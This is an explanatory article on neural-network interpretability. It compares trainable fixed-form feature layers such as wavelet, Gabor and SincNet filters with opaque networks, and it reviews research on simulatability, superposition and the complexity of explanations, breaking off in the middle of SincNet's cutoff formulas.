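# Interpretable-by-design feature layers as an alternative to large opaque neural networks

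## What a feature layer does and what is being proposed

A neural network is a chain of calculations with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set in training by repeated correction on examples. Large networks have millions or billions of parameters. The first part of a network turns raw input, such as the samples of a sound recording or the voltages of a heart trace, into quantities that the rest of the network can use. An interpretable-by-design feature layer replaces the thousands of adjustable numbers in this part with a formula that its designer chooses in advance. Training sets only a handful of parameters in that formula, and each has a physical meaning, such as a pitch or a moment in time.

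Ámon, Fenech and colleagues (2025), in *Rational Gaussian wavelets and corresponding model driven neural networks*, argue that models that perform well usually have a great many parameters, which are "difficult to interpret by humans". Their example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which has roughly 175 billion. They add that such models are expensive to deploy where answers must come in real time, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as in driving or medicine. They propose instead a layer that describes a signal with a few wavelets, which are short wave-like curves that the layer stretches and shifts to match parts of the signal. Training adjusts the stretch and position of each curve, and the shape that all of them share. In their test, which was to pick out a common kind of irregular heartbeat, the layer had 31 adjustable numbers and reduced 300 samples of heart trace to 10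 features.

The wavelet layer is an alternative to the ordinary first layer of a network that works on signals, so comparing 31 with GPT-3's 175 billion makes the proposal sound bigger than it is. GPT-3 processes text, while the wavelet layer processes heartbeats and sits at the front of a small network with a single hidden layer of 15 units. Ámon and colleagues describe models of this family as "partially interpretable", since only part of the network changes.

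### Samples, filters and frequencies

A computer stores one second of sound, recorded at 16,000 samples per second, as a list of 16,000 numbers, each giving the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. One possible task is to decide from these numbers whether a drone is flying nearby.

A layer is one step in the chain. It turns one list of numbers into another, and its parameters determine how. The simplest kind, a fully connected layer, computes each output as a weighted sum of all the inputs. With 16,000 inputs, one output needs 16,000 weights, and 200 outputs need 3.2 million. This kind of layer is also poorly suited to sound. If the drone's whine starts a hundredth of a second later, every sample of it moves 160 places down the list and is multiplied by a different weight. Ungvári, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Classification and detection of multiple UAVs using rational Gaussian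 wavelet neural networks*, trained networks on short studio clips to distinguish background noise, one drone and several drones. A fully connected network got 48% right, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding a convolutional layer in front of the same fully connected layers raised accuracy to about 91%.

Convolution works with filters. A filter is a short list of weights, or coefficients: 401 of them, say, which at this sampling rate cover 25 milliseconds. To convolve the sound with the filter is to slide the short list along the long one and compute, at every position, the weighted sum of the samples under it. For a sound x and a filter h with L coefficients, the output at position n is

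y[n] = h[0]·x[n] + h[1]·x[n−1] + … + h[L−1]·x[n−L+1]

The same 401 weights serve for the whole second. A whine that starts late gives the same output, only later.

A filter's effect on a sound depends on the curve its coefficients trace. For example, they can trace a 440 Hz sine wave (the A that orchestras tune to) that lasts eleven cycles, or 25 milliseconds, and fades out at both ends. As this filter slides over a 440 Hz tone, its crests and troughs line up with those of the tone at some positions. There, every product of a coefficient and a sample is positive, so the sum is large. Over a 2,000 Hz tone, each crest of the filter covers both crests and troughs of the tone, so the positive and negative products cancel.

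Engineers summarise this behaviour with the filter's frequency response, which McGill University's *Digital filters* describes as a record of how the filter affects a sine wave of each frequency. The magnitude of the response at a given frequency is the wave's amplitude after filtering divided by its amplitude before. Anyone with the filter's coefficients can compute the response with a Fourier transform, the standard method for splitting a signal into sine waves. For the filter above, a plot of the magnitude has a single hump at 440 Hz. A band-pass filter lets through one band of frequencies and suppresses the rest. The middle of the band is the filter's centre frequency, and the band's width is its bandwidth. A filterbank is a set of band-pass filters, each with its own band.

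### Features that people designed

For a long time, engineers designed the features themselves rather than training this stage. For sound, they usually started with the spectrogram. To make a spectrogram, a program cuts the second of sound into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, starting a new window every 10 milliseconds, and uses a Fourier transform to compute how much energy each window has at each frequency. This gives about 100 windows of 400 samples, each covering 201 frequencies spaced 40 Hz apart from 0 to 8,000 Hz. When the result is plotted with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis, a steady whine appears as a horizontal line.

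The mel filterbank condenses this picture. It places a row of triangular filters along the frequency axis, and each filter adds up the energy in its band. The bands are narrow and close together at low frequencies and wide at high ones, which roughly matches how people hear pitch. A logarithm then compresses each sum to imitate how people hear loudness. *End-to-End Speech Recognition From the Raw Waveform* (2018) gives the standard settings as 40 filters, a 25-millisecond window and one output every 10 milliseconds, so the 16,000 samples become about 4,000 numbers. All of this is fixed before training, and each number can be plainly described as the energy around a certain pitch at a certain moment.

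Critics of the mel filterbank object that its designers built it around human hearing, not that it is hard to read. *LEAF* (Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues, 2021), which presents a trainable replacement from Google Research, collects the objections. Researchers have revised the mel scale several times, and later work failed to replicate the listening experiments behind it. Others have proposed better compressions than the logarithm for particular speech tasks. The scale is also coarse at high frequencies, so it is poorly suited to tasks that rely on information there. *Interpretable Convolutional Filters with SincNet* (Ravanelli and Bengio, 2018) adds that the filterbank's smoothing may blur the narrow bands that carry a speaker's pitch and vocal resonances.

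Still, the old design is hard to replace. Small shifts and distortions of the sound barely change its output, which is useful for any classifier. Zeghidour and colleagues observed in 2021 that most leading systems for audio classification, speech recognition and speaker recognition used it.

### Features that training finds

The opposite approach is to feed the raw samples to a convolutional layer and let training set every coefficient of every filter separately. This unconstrained convolution has 16,040 parameters if it uses 40 filters of 401 coefficients each. In computer vision, networks that learn from raw pixels displaced hand-designed features, and *Learning Filterbanks from Raw Speech for Phone Recognition* (2017) predicted that the same would happen in speech recognition. Its filters started as near copies of the mel filterbank and were then trained. On a standard test of recognising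 individual speech sounds, the same networks did better with the trained filters than with the mel filterbank.

Filters learned this way are harder for a person to interpret. When Ravanelli and Bengio plotted the frequency responses of ordinary convolutional filters trained to identify speakers, some looked like noise and others had several separate humps. Zeghidour and colleagues began with 40 filters in an orderly mel arrangement and found that after training they were spiky and scattered widely across the frequency axis, so starting with readable filters does not guarantee that they stay readable. Each filter's frequency response is quick to compute, but it is an irregular curve that nobody can sum up in a sentence, and there are 40 of them.

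### A formula with a few free numbers

The fixed-form layer falls between these two. Like the unconstrained layer, it can use convolution, but a formula generates each filter's 401 coefficients from a few parameters, so they cannot vary independently. LEAF uses the formula for a Gabor filter, a sine wave under a bell-shaped curve, much like the 440 Hz filter described earlier. Each filter has two parameters, its centre frequency and its bandwidth, so forty filters need 80 parameters, compared with 16,040 for the unconstrained layer and none for the mel filterbank.

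SincNet, the layer that Ravanelli and Bengio propose, also has two parameters per filter, the lower and upper edges of the band. A layer of 80 such filters with 100 coefficients each has 160 parameters, compared with 8,000 in the unconstrained version. Doubling the filter length raises the unconstrained count to 16,000 but leaves SincNet's at 160.

Training works much as it does in any network. It might move a filter's centre frequency from 440 to 452 Hz, which changes all 401 coefficients together. Whatever values training settles on, the result is still a band-pass filter with a single band. Anyone who knows the formula can rebuild the filter exactly from a description such as "centred on 452 Hz, 60 Hz wide".

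The drawback is that the layer cannot form any shape outside its formula. If the best sign of a drone is two frequency bands sounding at once, an unconstrained filter can respond to both. A Gabor layer needs two filters, and the back end, meaning everything in the network after the feature layer, has to detect the combination.

Kovács, Bognár and colleagues (2020) made the same compromise for heart traces rather than audio in *VPNet*, the forerunner of the wavelet layer. They judged handcrafted features to be usually suboptimal for the learning task as a whole, and found that the parameters of deep convolutional networks have "no or little physical meaning", which is a problem in a clinic, where results need to be explainable as well as accurate. Their layer fits the signal with a family of curves that the designer chooses. They suggest that for magnetic resonance imaging the curves could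 be decaying exponentials, and the learned decay rate would carry information about the type of tissue.

### By design or after the fact

This design makes part of a model readable by construction. The alternative is to train an opaque network for accuracy and then use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation. For the drone detector, that might be a plot of which moments in the second most affected the verdict. The main argument for post-hoc explanation is that it does not reduce accuracy. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that people can interpret opaque models afterwards "without sacrificing predictive performance". The main argument for interpretability by design is faithfulness. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which is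 true to what the model computes, whereas a separate explanation cannot match the model everywhere. If it did, it could replace the original model. If an explanation agrees with its model nine times in ten, it is wrong once in ten, and the user cannot tell when. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make a related point about language models. Post-hoc tools explain a network that was not trained to make the explanation valid, so a tool may find that the network contains some information without showing that the network uses it.

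Rudin describes an interpretable model as one that is usually "constrained in model form". A fixed-form layer fits that description well, though this applies only to the layer itself.

### What a builder or a judge has to settle

Anyone building such a layer, or deciding whether to believe a paper about one, faces six questions. They are best answered in order, because later answers are of little use without the earlier ones.

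1. What has to be readable, and to whom? Lipton asks that any claim of interpretability fix a specific definition. A cardiologist may want to know which part of the heartbeat counted. An engineer may only want to check that the drone detector is not responding to wind.

2. Which transform suits the signal? Three of the people behind the wavelet layer for heartbeats also worked on the drone detector, and there they gave up the earlier layer's curve-fitting method. It depends on signals that repeat, or nearly repeat, and drone noise in short clips does not. They used convolution instead.

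3. Did training work? *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* (2025) cites two studies in which LEAF's filters ended training close to where they began. Centre frequencies that never moved record the designer's choice of starting values and reveal very little about the data.

4. What does the layer cost in accuracy? Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability must cost accuracy, but her strongest cases involve data that already come as meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and number of past crimes. Raw sound does not. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the less cheerful view that performance often drops as models become more interpretable. On drones, Ungvári and colleagues beat a matching convolutional network on two tasks (92.5% against 90.6%, and 90.6% against 89.6%) and lost on another (99.2% against 99.97%). In both wins the ranges over five training runs overlap,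 so a tie would be a fair description.

5. Is the reading right? A filter centred on 440 Hz does pass 440 Hz. Whether the back end relies on that band is a separate matter, and so is whether drones really differ from other sounds there. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model does not establish that the model works as the phenomenon works. Their target is post-hoc explanation, but a layer that is readable by design leaves the same gap.

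6. What remains unreadable? In the heartbeat network, the 10 features pass to 15 hidden units and then to one output. That back end has about 180 parameters, nearly six times as many as the wavelet layer, and none of them comes with a physical meaning.

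## Why networks with many parameters are hard to interpret

Networks with many parameters are hard to interpret for three different reasons. Nobody has time to follow billions of calculations. A single parameter usually means nothing on its own. And even a computer may take too long to answer some questions about a network's output. Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved, so anyone who proposes a smaller or simpler network has to say which problem it solves.

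### Too many steps to follow

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and do every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each word or piece of a word it processes. At one multiplication a second, a person would need about 5,500 years to process one word or piece of a word. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective but expects disagreement about it to span only several orders of magnitude, which is too little to make GPT-3 simulatable.

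Some models that are usually considered easy to interpret fail the same test. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With 100,000 inputs, this calculation would take a person more than a day at the same pace. Long lists of rules also fail, as do deep decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions. Lipton concludes that a compact neural network can be more transparent than any of these. A tree of yes-or-no questions that is 20 levels deep can have about a million end points, but any single prediction needs only 20 questions, so a person can follow one prediction without understanding the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

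Fixed-form layers can have few parameters but require many calculations. The Gabor layer described earlier has 80 parameters, but sliding its 40 filters of 401 coefficients across one second of sound takes about 257 million multiplications. Nobody can simulate that by hand, since it would take eight years at one multiplication a second. The layer can be readable only through what Lipton calls decomposability, which means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In a decision tree, for example, one question might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. In the Gabor layer, "passes the band around 440 Hz" describes what one filter's 401 coefficients do at all 16,000 positions.

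Decomposability requires meaningful inputs. Lipton points out that linear models often match deep networks only when engineers feed them heavily processed inputs, and the weights then apply to quantities that nobody can explain. Even with plain inputs, a weight's meaning can depend on what else the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A filter's centre frequency describes that filter regardless of the other filters, but the meaning of the weight that the back end gives to the filter can still depend on them.

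### What people do with a readable model

Simulatability is a claim about what people can do, so researchers can test it experimentally. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its prediction. The two models gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from the presentation.

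The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. After practicing on ten apartments, each participant estimated the prices of twelve more. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model guessed their model's predictions most accurately. But they did not follow that model more closely than other participants followed the eight-input model with hidden coefficients. On average, everyone would have done better by adopting the model's prediction.

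The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. In both experiments, the eight-input model with visible coefficients had the worst results of the four versions on three measures. People were least able to guess its predictions, strayed furthest from them on ordinary apartments and made the largest pricing errors. The researchers had not planned that last comparison in advance, so it deserves a little less weight.

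In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible coefficients disappeared. The fourth tested a possible reason for the disadvantage by warning half of its 800 participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model if they saw no warning, but made no significant difference if they did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, meaning that people who are busy with the coefficients overlook how unusual the apartment is.

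The participants were members of the public using one kind of model for one task, and an engineer inspecting a filterbank may well behave differently. The researchers designed the misleading apartments after noticing the model's large coefficient for bathrooms, so readable parameters helped people searching the model for weaknesses, even though they hindered people using it case by case. This is a reason to give the heartbeat detector's 31 wavelet parameters to the engineer who audits it, and to test them with cardiologists before showing them on a hospital screen.

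### Weights without a meaning of their own

Suppose that somebody did have 5,500 years to spare. Most of the numbers would still mean nothing one by one, and part of the reason is that their positions in the network are arbitrary. A network with one hidden layer computes

h = σ(W₁x + b₁), y = W₂h + b₂

Here x is the input, y is the result, and h contains the outputs of the hidden units, which are the intermediate quantities the network computes to get y. Each row of W₁ contains the weights of one hidden unit, and the matching entry of b₁ is that unit's bias. The function σ acts on each unit separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ determines how one unit's output contributes to y.

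Swapping the first two rows of W₁, the first two entries of b₁ and the first two columns of W₂ leaves y unchanged for every input, because each unit still receives and sends what it did before. A layer of 100 units has 100! possible orders, about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷, and they all give the same function. With several hidden layers the factorials multiply, provided that no two units in a layer have identical parameters, as *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) explains. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) traces the observation to papers from 1990 and 1993.

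The weight in row 17, column 4 therefore has no meaning that carries over from one network to another. Two training runs can arrive at the same function with weights that are far apart, and *Model Merging* (2026) explains that this is why simply interpolating between the weights of two trained networks tends to fail. With ReLU, the size of a weight is also arbitrary, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

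Reordering cannot fully explain why large networks are hard to interpret, because fixed-form layers have the same symmetry. A designer can reorder 40 Gabor filters in 40! ways, as long as the back end's weights move with them. The coefficients inside each filter must stay in order because, as *Interfaces and Modules* notes, rearranging them produces a different convolution. Each filter keeps its own label when the filters are reordered, so anyone can sort them by centre frequency and compare two training runs line by line. Ordinary hidden units can't be matched this way because they have no label that stays with them.

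### Units that take part in several concepts

An analyst could try to label each unit by finding out what it responds to. This works for some units, but others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers the explanation that a network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern across several units and letting the patterns overlap.

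Two units can represent three concepts in this way. Concept A sets the pair of units to (1, 0), B sets it to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these patterns point 120 degrees apart. To check for A, the next layer multiplies the two outputs by A's own pattern and adds the products. If A is present, the result is 1. If B or C is present instead, the result is −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. The scheme works as long as the concepts occur one at a time. When A and B occur together, the outputs add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for A and B each return only 0.5. Sharing units therefore causes few errors when concepts are rare, because they seldom occur together. However, neither unit can be labeled with a single concept, since the first takes part in all three and the second in both B and C.

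*Toy Models of Superposition* compares this account with real networks. In the image classifier InceptionV1, polysemantic units become more common in later layers, which fits the account because late concepts, such as a floppy ear, are rarer than the simple Gabor-like patterns that early layers detect. In language models, units in the first layers are often extremely polysemantic, which also fits if the concepts at that stage are very rare. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of trained networks, classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition.

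If the account is right, shrinking a network could make it harder to interpret, because the same number of concepts would have to share fewer units. Adding units may not solve the problem either, since polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity.

A fixed-form layer avoids part of this problem. A Gabor filter centred on 440 Hz responds to sound near that frequency, and training cannot change that. But it responds to both a drone's whine and an orchestra tuning up, so its output alone doesn't identify the source. The formula guarantees that the filter has a physical meaning, which may not match a concept the user cares about.

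### How hard it is to compute an explanation

When a model rejects a loan application, the applicant may not care about its parameters and just want to know what they would have to change. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) treats such questions as computational problems and studies how the computation needed to answer them grows with the size of the model. It defines one kind of model as more interpretable than another if answering questions about its decisions takes less computation.

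The comparison covers three kinds of model, all with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. The linear model outputs yes if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. The decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin. The multilayer network has one or more hidden layers of ReLU units.

| Question about one verdict | Linear model | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
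|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs would have to change to reverse it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set of inputs settle it? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete |

"Fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems with no known fast method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They also believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete problems are harder still.

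Linear models do well on the first three questions because a program can rank their inputs. For example, a model might have three inputs with weights 5, 3 and 1 and a threshold of 4. If all three inputs are "yes", the total is 9. The top input reaches the threshold alone, so the case passes whatever the other two are. Switching it off leaves 4, which still passes, but switching off the second as well leaves 1, so reversing the result takes two changes. A multilayer network has no such ranking, because an input can raise the result in one combination and lower it in another. In the worst case a program has to try combinations, and there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose ten inputs out of 300.

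The table supports the common belief that linear models and trees are easier to interpret than deep networks. It does not rank linear models against trees, because each is easier to interpret on a different question. It also does not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the hardness results already hold for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues used a finer theory to make that distinction. They showed, for example, that determining how few changes reverse a verdict is easier for networks with six layers than for networks with 36. This result depends on an unproved assumption about complexity classes and on a limit to the number of digits in each weight.

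These results concern the worst case within a whole class of models, and a particular trained network may be much easier to explain. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have captured what people mean by interpretability. Their results also matter little for networks with few inputs, where brute force works. A feature layer could help here by giving the network behind it fewer inputs. To explain the heartbeat detector's output in terms of its 10 features, there are only 1,024 sets of features to test, compared with 2³⁰⁰ sets for the 300 raw samples.

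Later work suggests that the difficulty comes more from how parts combine than from how big they are. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studied models that decide by a vote among smaller models. Explanations stayed intractable even when each smaller model had a fixed, small size. This was true even for two linear models, because an input can push one towards yes and the other towards no, so there is no longer a single ranking of the inputs. Explanations remained tractable for a small number of decision trees. Two trees with 100 end points each, for example, have only 10,000 pairs of end points, and a computer can check them all.

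Removing the combinations has the opposite effect. A neural additive model gives each input a small network of its own and adds up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Each small network can contain many meaningless weights, but it has only one input, so anyone can plot its output as a curve. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for finding the smallest set of inputs that settles a verdict. The method first calculates how far each curve could move the total towards the opposite verdict if its input varied within a chosen range. It ranks the inputs by that amount, then searches the ranking by repeated halving. After the ranking, the number of formal checks grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so doubling the inputs adds about one check. In an ordinary network, the number of checks can grow exponentially.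 According to the paper, the plots alone can mislead, because a curve drawn from sampled points can miss a dip that would reverse the verdict.

### Small networks that resist analysis

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The collection is a direct test of whether the number of parameters is the main obstacle to understanding a network, since a network with a few hundred parameters would be easy to understand if it were. The networks ARC studied longest take a short list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

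ARC sets a high standard for explaining a network: the explanation should let someone work out the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights instead of trying examples. The researchers fully met this standard for a network with 10 parameters. They went through the six regions of input space in which it behaves linearly and derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They consider a network with 32 parameters "more-or-less" understood. They have not fully understood the next network they put substantial effort into, which has 432 parameters and 16 hidden units. They found roles for five of the units. For example, one approximately stores the largest number seen before the most recent one, and another stores the amount by which the most recent number exceeds that maximum. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections, and the researchers could not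 use what they knew to estimate the network's accuracy adequately.

They also built a network for the same task by hand. It has 22 hidden units and 726 weights, counting zeros, and reaches 99% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. Although the hand-built network is larger, it is the one people understand, because its designers chose a purpose for its units before setting the weights.

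The wavelet layer in the heartbeat detector has 31 parameters, almost the same number as ARC's 32-parameter network. A short list of positions, stretches and shape settings is enough to describe the layer, while describing the network's 32 weights took two sets of research notes. The comparison somewhat favors the wavelet layer, since nobody has derived the heartbeat detector's accuracy from its parameters either, but it does show that parameter count alone is a poor measure of how hard a network is to interpret.

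Networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour dial, can learn different methods for the same task. Early analysis found that these networks place each number on a dial as an angle and add the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) then showed that other small networks instead average the two points on the dial and use the direction of that average to find the answer. The average of two opposite numbers, such as 2 and 8, falls at the centre and has no direction, so a single copy of this method is unreliable, and the networks often ran several copies in parallel.

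Neither account was complete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) noted that the 2023 work had confirmed what the middle layer did by trying every input, but had not explained how the layer did it, and set out to explain this. A few months later, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that both methods are versions of one more abstract procedure. Researchers were thus still revising their account of small networks trained on simple arithmetic almost two years after the pizza method was discovered.

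### Large models with simple parts

The evidence that larger models are harder to interpret is more mixed than usually assumed. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) examined attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, in six language models with between 160 million and 7 billion parameters. One task was to supply the last word of a sentence about two named people. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands over a mango, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Venkatesh switched off heads one at a time, most important first, and counted how many it took for the model to lose 80% of its performance.

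In the three Pythia models, that took five heads at 160 million parameters, two at 1.4 billion and three at 6.9 billion. In the three Qwen2.5 models, it took one head at every size. The families differed more on recalling facts that every model in a family knew, which took 135, 50 and 93 removals in the Pythia models, from smallest to largest, and again one in each Qwen model. On these two tasks, the number did not rise steadily with size in either family. On a third task, continuing a repeated random sequence, the number in Pythia rose from 22 at 1.4 billion parameters to 28 at 6.9 billion.

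Venkatesh attributes the difference to Qwen's design, in which groups of heads share some parameters, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and recipe. The cause therefore remains uncertain. The sharing also makes the counts hard to compare, because one removal in the largest Qwen model can disrupt seven heads at once. A head can be necessary for a task even if nobody can describe what it does. The study gives good reason to doubt that models simply become harder to interpret as parameter count increases, but it does not show that anyone understands a model with 7 billion parameters. Venkatesh cites earlier work that found larger language models denser and harder to take apart.

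Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how well people could predict the behaviour of features in vision models, analysing 13,400 responses from 377 participants. They first used a separate tool, a sparse autoencoder, to break each model's internal activity into features. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, a small model trained on labelled images scored 80.3 and a larger one of the same type scored 86. Four general-purpose models of the larger size, trained by other methods, scored between 71 and 79.7. In the only pair that differed mainly in size, the larger model was easier to interpret, and training method made a considerable difference among models of equal size. Because the features came from the autoencoder, the study does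 not show that the models' own units have clear meanings.

Colin and colleagues also asked participants to describe features and rate their own confidence. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, but it came last on the clicking task, so people's feeling that they understand a feature is poor evidence of whether they do.

Madsen and colleagues studied language models with a built-in module for human-readable concepts. All four of their interpretability measures improved as training compute increased by a factor of 1,000. They defined these measures themselves for models with their module, so the result does not apply to ordinary networks. It is still evidence against the idea that a model designed to be interpretable must become less so as it grows.

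### What a remedy would have to change

Reducing the number of parameters shortens the calculation, and the two-input price model was the easiest to predict. But using fewer parameters seems to be the weakest remedy on its own. ARC's 432-parameter network is tiny by current standards and is still hard to explain, and packing the same concepts into fewer units may make each unit harder to label.

Giving each parameter a meaning makes a model easier to inspect than simply reducing the number of parameters does. This meaning is the main difference between 31 wavelet parameters and 32 ordinary weights, and because of it, the arbitrary order of the filters does not matter. However, knowing what each parameter means is not enough to understand how they combine to produce the model's output.

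Limiting interactions addresses this problem directly, and it is why explanations of additive models take little compute. It also restricts what a model can learn. Suppose that either of two frequency bands alone indicates a drone, but both together indicate a lawnmower. An additive model cannot represent this rule, whatever curve it learns for each band. Milder approaches reduce interactions without eliminating them. Weight-sparse language models, for example, do this by setting most of their weights to zero.

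A fixed-form layer changes how many parameters there are and what each one means. It does little to reduce interactions between filters, because each filter's output already depends only on the sound and that filter's own parameters. The back end combines the bands, and the feature layer simplifies that stage only by giving it fewer numbers to combine.

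## Building a layer from band-pass filters and wavelets

A layer whose parameters have a physical meaning needs a formula that turns them into filters. The simplest formula defines each filter by the two edges of its frequency band, and SincNet uses it. In *Speaker Recognition from raw waveform with SincNet*, Ravanelli and Bengio (2018) derive this formula from textbook signal processing.

### A filter from two cutoffs

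The goal is a filter that passes every frequency between f₁ and f₂ at full strength and blocks all others. Plotted against frequency, its response is a rectangle. A low-pass filter, which passes everything below one cutoff, also has a rectangular response. Subtracting a low-pass filter with cutoff f₁ from one with cutoff f₂ leaves the band in between:

G(f) = rect(f / 2f₂) − rect(f / 2f₁)

The function rect equals 1 when the number in brackets lies between −½ and ½, and 0 otherwise, so rect(f / 2f₂) equals 1 for all frequencies between −f₂ and f₂. Negative frequencies appear because the Fourier transform represents a sine wave as a pair of components, one at f and one at −f. Frequencies in the formulas are fractions of the sampling rate. At 16,000 samples per second, 1,600 Hz becomes 0.1, and the highest frequency the samples can represent (the Nyquist frequency) is 0.5, or 8,000 Hz.

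Convolution needs coefficients, and the inverse Fourier transform supplies them. For a low-pass filter with cutoff c, it adds up equal amounts of every cosine with a frequency between −c and c:

∫ cos(2πfn) df = sin(2πcn) / (πn) = 2c · sinc(2πcn)

The integral runs from −c to c, n counts samples from the middle of the filter, and sinc(x) means sin(x)/x, with sinc(0) = 1. Subtracting one low-pass filter from the other gives the SincNet filter:

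g[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n)

The correct argument to sinc depends on how the software defines the function. NumPy and PyTorch define it as sin(πx)/(πx), so the code has to pass 2f₂n instead of 2πf₂n.

At 16,000 samples per second, a band from 300 to 3,400 Hz, roughly that of an old telephone line, has cutoffs of 0.01875 and 0.2125 as fractions of the sampling rate. The middle coefficient is 2 × 0.2125 − 2 × 0.01875 = 0.3875. The next three on either side are 0.272, 0.035 and −0.117, and the rest oscillate around zero with shrinking amplitude. Raising the lower cutoff to 400 Hz reduces the middle coefficient to 0.375 and changes nearly all the others.

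Training the cutoffs requires calculating how a small change in each one affects each coefficient g[n]. The derivative of g[n] is 2 cos(2πf₂n) with respect to f₂ and −2 cos(2πf₁n) with respect to f₁. Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to correct each parameter, can therefore adjust the cutoffs together with the rest of the network.

### Cutting the filter to length

An exact rectangle would need infinitely many coefficients. Ravanelli and Bengio kept 251. Cutting the curve off abruptly makes the response ripple inside the band and leak outside it, so they multiply the coefficients by a Hamming window, which fades them out towards both ends:

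w[n] = 0.54 + 0.46 cos(2πn / L)

L is the number of coefficients. The window equals 1 in the middle and about 0.08 at the ends. The 0.3875 above is therefore unchanged. The SincNet papers print this formula with a minus sign, which is correct if n starts at the first coefficient. In code that counts n from the middle, the minus sign would suppress the centre of the filter and keep the ends. Other common windows made no significant difference to the results.

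The window reduces the leakage but makes the edges of the band less steep. With 251 coefficients at 16,000 samples per second, the response takes about 200 Hz to fall from full strength to almost nothing, which matters much more for narrow bands than for a telephone band. If training moves the cutoffs to 440 and 500 Hz, the parameters describe a band 60 Hz wide, but the filter passes a band more than 100 Hz wide. The number of coefficients limits how steep the edges can be. *Acoustic neural networks* (2025), which recognises spoken digits with a design meant to be physically buildable, uses only five sinc filters of 101 samples each. At 16,000 samples per second, each edge of such a filter would be about 500 Hz wide. Anyone who reports learned cutoffs should therefore also plot the actual frequency response.

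Nothing in the formula stops training from pushing f₁ below zero or above f₂. SincNet therefore feeds the formula with adjusted values, |f₁| for the lower cutoff and f₁ + |f₂ − f₁| for the upper one. As printed, the second expression can fail. If training reaches f₁ = −0.2 and f₂ = 0.1, the lower cutoff becomes 0.2 and the upper one 0.1. Using |f₁| + |f₂ − f₁| keeps them in order. Chowdhury, Samui and Saha (2026), in *SincDPNet*, use a tidier version in a network that recognises bathroom sounds, such as running taps and flushing toilets, for monitoring older people without cameras. Training adjusts two numbers, a and b, and the cutoffs are

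f₁ = f_min + |a|, f₂ = min(f₁ + f_min + |b|, ½)

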